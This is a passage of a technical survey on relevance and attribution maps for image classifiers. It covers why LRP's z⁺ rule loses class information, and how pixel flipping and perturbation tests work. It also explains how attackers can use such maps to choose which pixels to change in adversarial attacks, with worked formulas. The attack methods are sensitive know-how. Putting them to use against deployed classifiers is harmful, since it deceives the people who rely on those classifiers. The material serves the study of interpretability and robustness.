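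In the limit, the product has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of a single vector. The map at the bottom then has the same pattern whatever relevance enters at the top, and the upper layers affect only its size and sign. Scaling the map for display also removes differences in size. Conservation does not prevent this, because two maps can have the same pattern and still sum to different logits.

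The layers in this example share one matrix, but the result doesn't require that. Sixt and colleagues prove it for any sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, provided the limit has no zero column and no two columns at right angles. A real network has a finite number of layers, so the product only comes close to rank one. In their simulations, the product approached rank one exponentially fast.

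Convolutional layers slow the process down because they mix only neighbouring positions. With 1 × 1 kernels, which don't mix positions at all, the pattern settles separately at each position. But the last stage of ResNet-50 has only 7 × 7 positions, so a few 3 × 3 convolutions are enough to connect them all.

Negative shares remove the guarantee. If each neuron gives a share of 1.5 to the neuron directly below it and −0.5 to the other, the relevances after two layers are (2.5, −1.5) for class A and (−1.5, 2.5) for class B. After six layers they are (32.5, −31.5) and (−31.5, 32.5), so the relevances for the two classes have moved further apart. They differ almost entirely in sign, so plotting absolute values gives (32.5, 31.5) and (31.5, 32.5), which look almost the same.

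### Which rules lose the class

Sixt and colleagues ran three tests of the methods on 200 images per network. Two of them compared relevance maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. One compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The other, a weight-randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, compared the maps before and after replacing the trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer.

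The third test keeps the network unchanged and starts the backward pass from two random sets of relevances. It compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. If the similarity is close to 1 by the time they reach the lower layers, the starting values hardly matter.

| Method | Do different starting relevances converge? |
|---|---|
| z⁺ rule, including deep Taylor decomposition | Yes, among the fastest |
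| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2 | Yes |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 5 | Less strongly on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| PatternAttribution, which estimates each neuron's signal from data | Yes, more slowly |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes |
| Basic rule | No |
| DeepLIFT | No |

The converging methods reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, except for α = 5 on VGG-16, which scored lower. Depth was not essential, since the median for the z⁺ rule was above 0.999999 on a network with only six layers. In the random-class test, the converging methods had SSIM scores close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

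The basic rule avoids convergence because it is the same as gradient × input in a ReLU network without biases, and the gradient's matrices have both positive and negative entries. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 also passes on negative relevance but still converges, so negative relevance alone is not enough to prevent it. Much larger values of α and β do prevent convergence, but they make the maps noisy.

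DeepLIFT explains the difference between a network's output for the image and its output for a reference image. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets negative weights convert one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this conversion, DeepLIFT converged too.

Composites, which use different rules in different layers, solve part of the problem. With the basic rule in VGG-16's dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in its convolutional layers, the map does change with the upper layers, but mostly by making whole regions stronger or weaker. The detail within each region stays the same. An attacker could therefore use such a map to choose a region for a given class, but not the pixels inside it. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the composites' maps still converged across the whole image.

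Contrastive LRP subtracts a map for the other classes from the map for the target class. Sixt and colleagues object that this doesn't prevent the convergence. The subtraction can still help as long as the convergence is incomplete. In the two-neuron example, the difference between the classes after six layers is (0.0007, −0.0007), which is tiny but has the right signs. With more layers, it would eventually become smaller than the rounding error.

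People overlooked the problem for years partly because most pictures in MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet show one kind of object. A map that covers the object looks right for the correct class, and few users ask for the map for a wrong class.

### Root points that can justify any map

Deep Taylor decomposition was meant to justify the z⁺ rule mathematically, so Sixt and Landgraf asked whether the theory could have prevented this failure. A Taylor expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear piece of the network as the input, called the input's linear region. They prove that expanding each neuron separately does not enlarge this region, so the root point for a layer must still lie within the linear region of the network from that layer upwards.

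They then checked where the roots lie by computing them explicitly for 1,000 random inputs to a small network with random weights, three layers of ten neurons and no positive biases. With the gamma rule at γ = 1, only 38.70% of the roots had the same gradient as the input. The other 61.30% lay outside the valid region, and some of the 38.70% may have too, because two regions can share a gradient. The basic, w² and z⁺ rules also fell short of the required 100%. For 13.85% of the gamma rule's roots, the network's output was exactly the same as for the input, which leaves no difference to explain.

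A small untrained network is enough to disprove a general claim, but it does not show how often roots miss the valid region in a trained classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse, because they can have far more linear regions.

Valid roots do not settle the matter either. Suppose that every layer's root stays fixed while its input varies slightly. The root then drops out of every derivative, and the chain rule turns the whole procedure into a form of gradient × input:

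R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists pixel by pixel. This result is awkward for deep Taylor decomposition, which its inventors designed to be more stable than the gradient.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue for a completely black image as a fixed reference, but they don't rely on the gradient at a single point. Their example is the function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient × input assigns x a relevance of zero, although F has risen by 1 since x = 0. Integrated gradients uses the gradients along the whole path from the reference and assigns x the full 1.

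If the roots move with the layer's input, the theory permits almost any map. The three-pixel network from the earlier sections shows how. Its score is f = 2h₁ − h₂, and at the image (1, 2, 1) the hidden neurons have the values h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. With the hidden root fixed at (0, 0), and a pixel root just short of the blank image, the relevances are (5, 2, −3). Now let the hidden root vary as

h̃₁ = h₁ − 3 and h̃₂ = 3h₂ − 6.

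For this image the hidden root is still (0, 0), and h₁ and h₂ still receive relevances of 6 and −2. The next expansion, however, uses the rate at which these relevances change. The relevance of h₁ is now 2(h₁ − h̃₁) = 6 whatever the pixels are, so it passes nothing down. The relevance of h₂ is −(h₂ − h̃₂) = 2h₂ − 6, which rises by 2 for each unit of h₂. The pixels receive

2 · (−1, 1, 1) ⊙ (1, 2, 1) = (−2, 4, 2).

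The relevances in this map sum to 4, so it satisfies conservation. But it assigns the first pixel negative relevance for class A, even though lowering that pixel is the quickest way to change the label.

The theory gives no reason to prefer one root over another, although nobody would choose these roots in practice and each named LRP rule fixes its own search direction. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, which are the only values that satisfy a set of four axioms. The Taylor derivation of the z⁺ rule therefore cannot guarantee that its maps depend on the class.

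### A benchmark with known answers

The strongest evidence for the z⁺ rule comes from Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They generated 10,000 images, each showing three to ten simple 3D objects on a plain grey surface, and asked a network questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" For 39,761 simple questions, a single object determines the answer, so a good map should place relevance on that object.

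The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. For those questions, Arras and colleagues measured the share of total relevance that falls on the object. They also took the top-ranked pixels, as many as the object covers, and counted how many lie on it.

| Method | Relevance on the object | Top-ranked pixels on the object |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, z⁺ with the box rule in the first layer | 85% | 72% |
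| z⁺ rule in every layer | 80% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 53% |
| Guided backpropagation | 58% | 53% |
| Gradient | 49% | 34% |
| Gradient × input | 43% | 31% |
| Grad-CAM | 9% | 17% |

The rules that lose class information did best. Using the epsilon rule in every layer did very poorly, and no composite beat the winning combination. Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for every method on this same benchmark. They also note that gradient × input would probably have done better if they had centred the pixel values around zero, since the grey background would then have received almost no relevance.

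They suggested that the convergence might matter only in very deep networks, since theirs had only 12 layers. They also questioned whether maps for different ImageNet classes should differ much. An image classifier detects all the important features in a picture, and only its last layer combines them into separate class scores. Similar maps may therefore be accurate, whereas a question changes which object matters.

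Sixt and Landgraf trained their own copy of the network, which reached 93.47% accuracy on the full set of questions, compared with 93.3% for the original. They made 1,000 z⁺ maps for the correct answer, for a wrong answer of the same kind (such as "cube" instead of "sphere") and for a different question about the same image. The maps for the correct and wrong answers looked the same, while changing the question moved the relevance to other objects.

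The difference arises because the network attaches a numerical summary of the question to every pair of image positions before the dense layers. The question therefore affects the activations from which the z⁺ rule computes its shares. The choice of answer enters only at the start of the backward pass, and convergence then removes its effect.

Both findings can be true, because the z⁺ maps reliably show which part of the image the network relies on, but not what in that part favours "sphere" over "cube". Sixt and Landgraf point out that someone could alter the last layers so that the network outputs "sphere" instead of "cube", and an auditor could not tell from the map.

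### What weight randomisation measures

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, defend the maps on different grounds in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They compared the weight-randomisation test with a test that replaces the highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred copies and measures the drop in the prediction. On 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients in the blurring test, although guided backpropagation does badly in the weight-randomisation test.

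Part of the discrepancy comes from noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so this factor is small and the maps count as very different. A method that returned random numbers would pass the test with an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage.

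The test also assumes that the map should change completely, but Binder and colleagues argue that an accurate map should change only in part. If the trained lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make that surface relevant. In ResNet-34, skip connections also carry information past the randomised layer, so the logits before and after randomisation remain strongly correlated.

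Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues derive a bound for two groups of neurons, where every activation in the stronger group is at least K times as large as any in the weaker one. If both groups have the same number of neurons and K is 10, the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution under random weights with a probability of at most about 3%.

They accept that a map should respond to the network's weights, but advise using the test only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank methods by their scores. Even the yes-or-no result can depend on whether the signs of the map's values are kept. Integrated gradients failed the test when Adebayo and colleagues used absolute values, but passed when other researchers kept the signs.

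These arguments weaken the case against LRP based on random weights, but they don't affect the mathematical result. The cat and spaniel maps came from a network with all its trained weights, and the test with random starting relevances uses neither random weights nor SSIM. The blurring test measures how well a map finds evidence for the class it explains, and a map can do this well but still be useless for telling two classes apart.

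*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the results, arguing that these maps represent the input information a network uses for its decision and should not be read as scores for the inputs. If so, an accurate outline of the cat does not imply a useful ranking of its pixels.

### Adversarial changes in a known place

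Adversarial examples can provide known answers for testing explanations. In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) changed only one region of a photograph until the network Inception v3 labelled it "wolf spider". The changed region caused the new label, so an explanation of "wolf spider" should highlight that region. They attacked up to ten regions of the same photograph separately, so that a method could not succeed by always marking the most prominent object.

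They started with 112 of their own photographs, which could not have been in the network's training data, and obtained 608 successful attacks. They then ranked three methods from 1 (best) to 3 by how well the highlighted pixels overlapped with the attacked region. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image, had a mean rank of 1.36, compared with 2.06 for guided backpropagation and 2.58 for the gradient. All three highlighted a substantial part of the attacked region and did clearly better than chance.

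The gradient came last, which is surprising because the attack followed the gradient. But the attack used gradients computed along the way, while the map shows the gradient at the finished image, which the network already classifies as a spider. LIME may also have had an advantage because it highlights whole segments of similar colour, and the attacked regions were also such segments, although a different program drew them.

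Göpfert and colleagues did not test LRP, so their ranking isn't direct evidence about its rules. Their design would suit the open question of whether LRP's maps depend on the class, because the attacked region supports the new label and not the old one. A map that depends on the class should mark that region much more for "wolf spider" than for the original class. The z⁺ rule would probably mark mostly the same pixels for both.

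### Choosing a rule for a given class

An attacker who only wants to remove the current label can use a map that hardly depends on the class, if the picture contains one main object. The map then shows which parts of the picture the network relies on, and damaging those parts may be enough. This would explain why guided backpropagation found the most damaging patches for VGG16 in Gu and colleagues' experiment.

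When an attacker aims for a particular wrong label, the z⁺ rule and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 are poor choices in deep networks. The basic rule and the epsilon rule with a small ε are suitable because their relevance values depend on the class throughout the backward pass. With either rule, the attacker can also start from the difference between two logits and get exactly the difference between their two maps. However, both rules produce maps with the gradient's noise. SGLRP's starting values include information about the rival classes, but much of it is lost before it reaches the pixels if the layers below use z⁺ rules.

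The gamma rule lies between the basic rule and z⁺, so a small γ should preserve more information about the class than a large one, but Sixt and colleagues did not test the gamma rule for convergence.

A rule that separates classes in one network may fail to do so in another. *CASE* (2025) compared maps for different classes across several architectures and found that the maps differed most clearly in DenseNet. On average, fewer than 20 channels of DenseNet's last convolutional layer respond to a given class, compared with several hundred in VGG, ResNet and ConvNeXt. Computing the maps from a different layer of DenseNet made the results less consistent.

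An attacker or auditor can check whether relevance maps depend on the class by computing signed maps for the target class and its strongest rival. If the two maps rank the pixels in almost the same order, neither can show which pixels to change to turn one label into the other.

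## Flipping the highest-scoring pixels until the label changes

Pixel flipping changes the pixels of an image in order of relevance and records how the prediction responds. Bach and colleagues introduced it as a test of their LRP maps. If a map is right about which pixels support a label, changing those pixels should destroy the label quickly. The procedure is also a simple attack, since it can continue until the network gives a wrong label:

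1. Compute the relevance map for the predicted class.
2. Sort the pixels from highest to lowest relevance.
3. Flip the next 1% of the pixels.
4. Run the network on the altered image. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise go back to step 3.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so each step flips about eight of them. Bach and colleagues sorted the pixels only once, before the first flip.

Flipping a pixel multiplies its value by −1. In the scaled digit images, white background pixels have the value −1 and black ink has the value 1, with very few pixels in between. A flip therefore erases ink or adds it. Because the background is −1 rather than zero, empty areas can also receive relevance. In the map for a handwritten 4, for example, the gap at the top received strong positive relevance.

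### Threes, fours and the other digits

The network had three hidden layers of 1,296 ReLU neurons each. Bach and colleagues trained it for a million iterations on digits shifted by up to four pixels, with black and white noise added. It reached 99.2% accuracy. They focused on two digits and averaged the predictions over 1,011 threes and 983 fours.

When Bach and colleagues flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, the prediction for the correct digit fell sharply. It also fell quickly when they flipped only background pixels with high relevance. These flips turned threes into eights, because the empty space on the left side of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8. A map that marks empty areas can therefore be correct, and the researchers decided against judging their maps by how much relevance falls on the ink.

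Flipping the pixels with relevance closest to zero had little effect at first, and the prediction for the correct digit declined very slowly. The researchers repeated the comparison for all ten digits and plotted the correct class against the strongest wrong class. When they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, the correct class declined quickly and the network eventually chose another digit. The decline was much slower when they started with the near-zero pixels. They also plotted random flips as a second baseline.

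All these results are curves that plot the average prediction against the share of flipped pixels. Bach and colleagues do not report how many flips a typical digit needed or how many digits changed their label, so their results cannot be compared directly with the attack by Papernot and colleagues, which changed 4.02% of the pixels on average.

The changes are also easy to see. Every flip moves a pixel across its whole range, so pixel flipping can keep the L0 distance (the number of changed pixels) small, but it reaches the maximum L∞ distance with the first flip. Some of the altered digits look like the new class to a person. If a 3 has become a readable 8, the network's new label is correct and the image is not an adversarial example.

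### Removing evidence for one class or against another

Flipping the highest-scoring pixels in the map for the predicted class removes evidence for that class. This is an untargeted attack, and the final label depends on the individual digit. Bach and colleagues show that different sevens ended up with different labels, as did different eights. They attribute this to handwriting style, which determines which other class a digit most resembles.

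For a targeted attack, they computed the map for a chosen wrong class and flipped the pixels with the most negative relevance first, which removes the evidence against that class. When they flipped pixels in images of threes to target "8", the prediction for "3" declined sharply. The network classified the digits as eights at some intermediate share of flipped pixels, so an attacker has to stop flipping at the right point.

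Flipping pixels to turn fours into nines worked less well. The prediction for "4" again fell sharply, but the prediction for "9" rose only moderately, because the flips left a noisy blob on top of a stick instead of a clean loop. In individual examples, the researchers stopped as soon as the label changed, and the targeted flips gave digits that looked plausible to people. One 4, for instance, became rounder at its lower left end.

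The first direction lowers the logit of "3", and the second raises the logit of "8". An attacker who wants a particular label would do better to rank pixels by their relevance for the difference between the two logits, which accounts for both effects.

### Why flipping by relevance works

In a linear classifier without a bias, the score is f = Σ_d w_d x_d, and the relevance of pixel d is its term, R_d = w_d x_d. Replacing x_d with some other value v changes the score by

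w_d (v − x_d).

A flip sets v = −x_d, which gives

w_d (−x_d − x_d) = −2 w_d x_d = −2R_d.

Flipping a pixel therefore changes the score by exactly −2R_d, where R_d is the pixel's relevance. Setting the pixel to zero removes its contribution, which changes the score by only −R_d. Flipping it also adds the opposite contribution, which subtracts R_d again.

In this linear case the effects of flips add up, so flipping a set K of pixels changes the score from f to f − 2 Σ_K R_d. With two classes and a boundary at zero, the label changes once the relevances of the flipped pixels add up to more than f/2. Flipping the pixels with the highest relevance first reaches this threshold with the fewest flips, because no other set of the same size has a larger sum.

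The same formula predicts the baselines' behavior. Flipping a pixel with relevance near zero hardly changes the score. In an image with n pixels, the average relevance is f/n, so each random flip lowers the score by 2f/n on average, and an attacker would have to flip about half the image to reach zero, or about 392 pixels for an MNIST digit.

The three-pixel network from the earlier sections shows how accurate the linear forecast is when a network has ReLUs. It computes h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − x₃), h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + x₃) and f = 2h₁ − h₂. For the image (1, 2, 1), the score is 4 and the basic rule gives relevances of (5, 2, −3).

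| Change to the image | h₁ | h₂ | Linear forecast for f | Actual f | Confidence in class A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 98.2% |
| Flip pixel 1 | 0 | 4 | −6 | −4 | 1.8% |
| Flip pixel 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Flip pixel 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| Set pixel 1 to zero | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 26.9% |
| Set pixel 2 to zero | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 88.1% |
| Set pixel 3 to zero | 4 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 99.9% |
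| Flip pixels 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 50% |

Flipping the most relevant pixel moves the score from 4 to −4, which changes the network's prediction from class A with 98.2% confidence to class B with the same confidence. Setting that pixel to zero also changes the label to B, but with only 73.1% confidence. Flipping the third pixel raises the confidence in class A, as expected from its negative relevance.

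The forecast of −6 for the first pixel is too low because the total input of h₁ falls to −1, where the ReLU switches the neuron off. The neuron then contributes 0 to the score instead of −2. The forecast for the second pixel is right only because both neurons switch off and the two errors happen to cancel.

The last row of the table shows the weakness of flipping pixels in a fixed order. After the first flip, only h₂ is active, and the score is x₁ − x₂ − x₃. The original map still lists the second pixel as evidence for class A, but it now counts in favour of class B, so flipping it raises the score from −4 back to 0. Stopping when the label first changes avoids this here, but in a large network the problem can arise long before the label changes. Recomputing the map after every flip would correct the order.

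Bach and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that LRP ranks pixels better than the gradient does. It used the basic rule without a stabiliser, which in a ReLU network makes each pixel's relevance equal to gradient × input. Nearly all the pixels have the value 1 or −1, so their relevance has the same size as their gradient. The relevance is positive exactly when flipping the pixel would move it in the direction that lowers the score. On these images, a pixel's contribution to the score is therefore almost the same as the score's sensitivity to that pixel, as long as the attacker keeps track of the sign.

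### Replacing patches of photographs

Multiplying pixels by −1 makes little sense for photographs, whose pixels take many values. Bach and colleagues pointed out that covering part of an image with a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore extended the method to patches and other kinds of change. They replaced 9 × 9 pixel patches with random values one at a time, starting with the most relevant.

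To summarise the resulting curve in one number, they used the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ_k [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L.

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps and L is the number of steps. The AOPC is the average fall in the score, so a better ranking gives a higher value. In the three-pixel network, if pixels are flipped instead of replaced with random values and L = 1, the AOPC is (0 + 8)/2 = 4 for flipping the first pixel, 2 for the second and −3 for the third. Choosing the pixel at random gives an average of 1.

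Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, SUN397 and MIT Places. They used one convolutional network for the ImageNet pictures and another, trained on MIT Places, for both sets of scenes. They replaced 100 patches in each image, each covering 0.157% of it, for a total of 15.7%. They repeated the random replacement ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

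Samek and colleagues compared four ways of ordering the patches: LRP, sensitivity, deconvolution and a random order. Deconvolution sends the class score back through the network's filters and discards negative signals on the way. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, and its epsilon rule did slightly better than its alpha-beta rule with α = 2. Deconvolution came second. Sensitivity did worse than a random order on SUN397, but on MIT Places it did clearly better at first. They suggest that the gradient is less reliable on SUN397 because the network was not trained on that collection.

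The advantage over a random order was much larger on ImageNet than on the scenes. Almost every part of a cluttered scene contains some evidence for the class, so the choice of pixels matters less. A relevance map should therefore help an attacker most with pictures of a single object.

*Evaluating the Visualization of What a DNN Has Learned*, the 2017 journal version, repeated the test with patches of 1 × 1, 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 19 × 19 pixels. The epsilon rule did best at every size. Deconvolution beat sensitivity only for patches of 9 × 9 pixels or more. The researchers attribute this to the size of the network's filters, which are 11 pixels wide. Deconvolution maps resemble the filters, so destroying a patch of similar size disrupts a filter's response, whereas changing a single pixel barely affects it.

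LRP did much better with ε = 100 than with ε = 0.01, and better still with ε = 1. A very small ε makes the epsilon rule nearly the same as the basic rule, and so close to gradient × input. LRP's advantage in this test therefore comes in large part from damping neurons whose contributions nearly cancel.

The test put sensitivity at a disadvantage in two ways. The researchers measured sensitivity by the size of the gradient across the three colour channels, which discards the gradient's direction. They also replaced patches with random values, while the gradient describes the effect of a small change in one particular direction. They say sensitivity's poor result does not contradict the success of gradient-based attacks. They were looking for regions where almost any change destroys the prediction. An attacker can choose the change as well as the region, so this result doesn't show which map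 an attacker should use.

### When altered images are unlike the training data

The main objection to pixel flipping is that the altered images look unlike anything the network saw in training. If adding a hundred squares of coloured noise to a photograph changes its label, the cause may be the squares themselves rather than the loss of the pixels underneath.

Samek and colleagues chose uniform random values because filling in realistic patches with a model would add that model's assumptions to the test, and because they wanted to see how the classifier behaves on images unlike real ones.

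*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for the objection. They picked pixels at random and deleted them, blurred them or replaced them with the average colour. In their examples, both a ResNet and a vision transformer change their labels even though most of the picture is still visible. When they removed pixels in order of relevance, some of the new labels were just as odd, such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "fountain".

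They also compared whole rankings. On all four of their networks, deleting pixels often failed to separate real relevance maps from random ones. Replacing pixels with the average colour had the same problem on the three convolutional networks. On those networks, SmoothGrad ranked first with all the usual replacements. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad benefits because its high scores are scattered across the picture, which makes the altered images look especially unnatural.

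Zimmermann and Loho (2026) scored many methods by pixel flipping on the VGG16 network in *Hidden Monotonicity*, and their results fit this explanation. In the table, higher scores are better, and "layer" means the layer where the method computes its map.

| Method | Pixel-flipping score |
|---|---|
| LayerCAM, layer 14 | 2.47 |
| Guided backpropagation, layer 2 | 2.30 |
| LRP with the gamma rule, layer 14 | 2.26 |
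| LRP with the gamma rule, input pixels | 1.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.85 |
| Random order | 1.59 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.25 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 |

The random order beats Grad-CAM++, which marks broad regions, and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the effect. A plausible reason is that isolated changes all over the picture do more damage than the same number of changes in one place. Random numbers seem unlikely to identify the important pixels better than these methods do.

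If flipping pixels changes the label for the wrong reason, the result misleads someone testing a relevance map, but an attacker still succeeds if people recognise the original object. However, if flipping random pixels works almost as well, the attacker gains little from computing the map.

### Painting in a plausible alternative

Cohen and colleagues' own answer to the objection is to replace the most relevant pixels with realistic content. Their method works as follows:

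1. Compute the relevance map and average it over patches of 16 × 16 pixels.
2. Remove the most relevant patches, from 10% to 50% of the image.
3. Let the image generator Stable Diffusion fill the gap, with the name of the classifier's second choice as the prompt.
4. Count a success only if the classifier now picks that second choice.

So a change to some unrelated label, such as "fountain", counts as a failure. The researchers also weight each success by comparing two maps for the second class, one made before the edit and one after. The weight is the share of the new map's most relevant pixels that lie in the repainted area or were already among the most relevant in the old map. If 60% lie in the repainted area and another 20% were already among the most relevant, the success counts as 0.8.

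This test separated the methods from one another and from random maps more clearly than the older replacements did. Different methods also scored best, with Grad-CAM or FullGrad ahead of SmoothGrad on the convolutional networks. In a user study, the test's ranking agreed much better with people's preferences. That agreement is limited evidence for the test, because people can prefer a map that outlines the object neatly even if the network relies on something else.

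The test's result now depends on the generator's quality as well as the map's. The test works only for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw, and the researchers stop at 50% because beyond that the generator often just adds another object. As an attack, the method has the same drawback as turning a 3 into a readable 8, because the new label is correct if the generator paints a convincing animal of the second class.

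### Repeating the test with other replacement values

An easier option is to keep the simple procedure and check whether its result holds with a different replacement value. It may not, because in the linear formula, replacing pixel d with the value v lowers the score by w_d(x_d − v), which depends on v. This drop equals the pixel's relevance measured from a reference image with the value v at that pixel. A map with a black reference therefore gives black pixels no relevance, even though replacing them with grey can change the score a great deal.

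Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compared versions of integrated gradients on two networks and three image collections. They measured the area under the probability curve as they replaced the most relevant pixels with the average colour of the training images, so lower values are better. Integrated gradients scored 0.264 with a black reference, 0.127 with a random-noise reference, and 0.090 when averaged over 16 random-noise references. Gradient × input scored 0.199.

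A single removal test can mislead. On ResNet-50, deconvolution scored well (0.158) even though its maps were virtually identical whichever class it explained. It did poorly in the reverse test, where the most relevant pixels are restored first and the probability should recover quickly.

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of two replacements. Kakati and Puhan studied VMamba, an image network that reads the picture as sequences in four scanning directions instead of using attention. They compared MambaLRP, a version of LRP for such networks, with their own method, MambaLIFT, which divides up the difference between the image's logit and a reference image's logit. They tested both on 1,000 images that they had not used to choose any settings.

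The table gives the results of replacing pixels with the average colour. Each score is the area under the curve when replacing the least relevant pixels first, minus the area when replacing the most relevant first. VMamba-B is the larger network.

| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, average-colour reference | 0.42 | 0.49 |
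| SmoothGrad | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Integrated gradients, noise references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |

MambaLIFT leads MambaLRP by 0.28 on the smaller network, VMamba-T, and by 0.09 on the larger one, VMamba-B. Both differences are statistically significant. When Kakati and Puhan instead replaced pixels with those from a blurred copy of the image, the lead almost disappeared, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.00 to 0.12 on VMamba-T and −0.03 to 0.09 on VMamba-B. So the ranking of two good methods can depend on what replaces the pixels. MambaLIFT's lead over integrated gradients with noise references was much larger and remained with the blurred replacement.

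Integrated gradients did badly with the average colour as its reference, even though the test replaced pixels with that same colour. In a deep network, matching the reference to the replacement colour is evidently not enough to rank the pixels well.

Gradient × input was hardly better than chance here. This may be partly because Kakati and Puhan ranked pixels by the absolute value of their relevance. In the three-pixel network, this would put the third pixel, with a relevance of −3, ahead of the second, with 2, although changing the third pixel strengthens class A. The propagation rule also mattered. On the images they used to choose settings, MambaLRP scored 1.89 with γ = 0 and 3.85 with γ = 0.25. As with the large ε on photographs, LRP ranked pixels much better when its rules differed more from the gradient.

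Other researchers have begun to use several replacements for the removed pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) replaces pixels with the average colour, starting with the least relevant. It then repeats the test with ROAD, which estimates each missing pixel from its surroundings and adds some noise, starting once with the most relevant pixels and once with the least relevant.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) compared relevance maps for a network that detects AI-generated pictures. Replacing pixels with the average colour instead of a blur changed the ranking of the methods, but the differences were too small to separate them with either replacement. A few images dominated the results. An attacker targeting a network like this would have no good evidence for choosing one map over another.

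## Adversarial attacks confined to the highest-scoring pixels

Pixel flipping makes the same kind of change to every pixel it picks. Bach and colleagues' test, for example, multiplies each one by −1. An attacker can usually do more damage by also choosing how to change each pixel. Several attacks therefore first use an attribution map, which scores each pixel's contribution to the prediction, to select the pixels, and then use a gradient or a search to determine how to change them.

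In the simplest version, the attacker turns the map into a mask B, which is 1 at the highest-scoring pixels and 0 elsewhere, and applies the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) only inside it:

x′ = x + ε · B ⊙ sign(∇J).

As before, ε limits the change to each value, J is the training loss and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A masked attack cannot beat the best unmasked attack with the same ε, because an attacker who can change every pixel can also make any change the mask allows. The mask is useful when the attacker can change only a limited number of pixels or wants to leave most of the picture untouched.

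### The best pixel depends on the budget

Suppose a linear classifier has weights (2, 5, −1) and its input is the image (1, 0.1, 0.5), where each pixel can take values from 0 to 1. The pixels contribute 2, 0.5 and −0.5, so the score is 2. The table shows how far an attacker can lower the score by changing one pixel.

| Pixel | Weight | Value | Fall if set to zero | Largest fall with a step of 0.1 | Largest fall with any legal change |
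|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the attacker can choose any value for a pixel, they should set the first pixel to zero, which brings the score down to the decision boundary. If the step is only 0.1, the second pixel is the better target because its weight is larger. That step reduces the second pixel to zero, so a larger step can't lower the score any further. Changing the first pixel lowers the score by the same amount at a step of 0.25, and by more at larger steps.

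A contribution map therefore suits large changes, and a sensitivity map suits small ones. But a contribution map can miss pixels that matter. The third pixel has the lowest relevance, yet raising it to 1 lowers the score by 0.5, as much as removing the second pixel. The most that changing a pixel can lower the score depends on the pixel's weight and on how far its value can still move in the harmful direction.

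### Early attacks on a few pixels

Papernot and colleagues' attack of 2015, often called the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, ranks pixels by how well raising them serves a chosen wrong class t. If z_j is the logit of class j, the score of pixel i is

S_i = (∂z_t/∂x_i) · |Σ_j≠t ∂z_j/∂x_i|.

The score is zero if raising the pixel would lower the target's logit or raise the sum of the others. If raising a pixel increases the target's logit at a rate of 3 and decreases the sum of the others at a rate of 2, its score is 3 × 2 = 6. A pixel that increases the target's logit at a rate of 5 but the sum of the others at a rate of 1 scores zero. The attack changes a pair of pixels, recomputes the map and repeats, so each ranking is based on the current image.

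An attacker without the weights can find useful pixels by trial. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, used a local search that needs only the network's outputs:

1. Pick 10% of the pixels at random.
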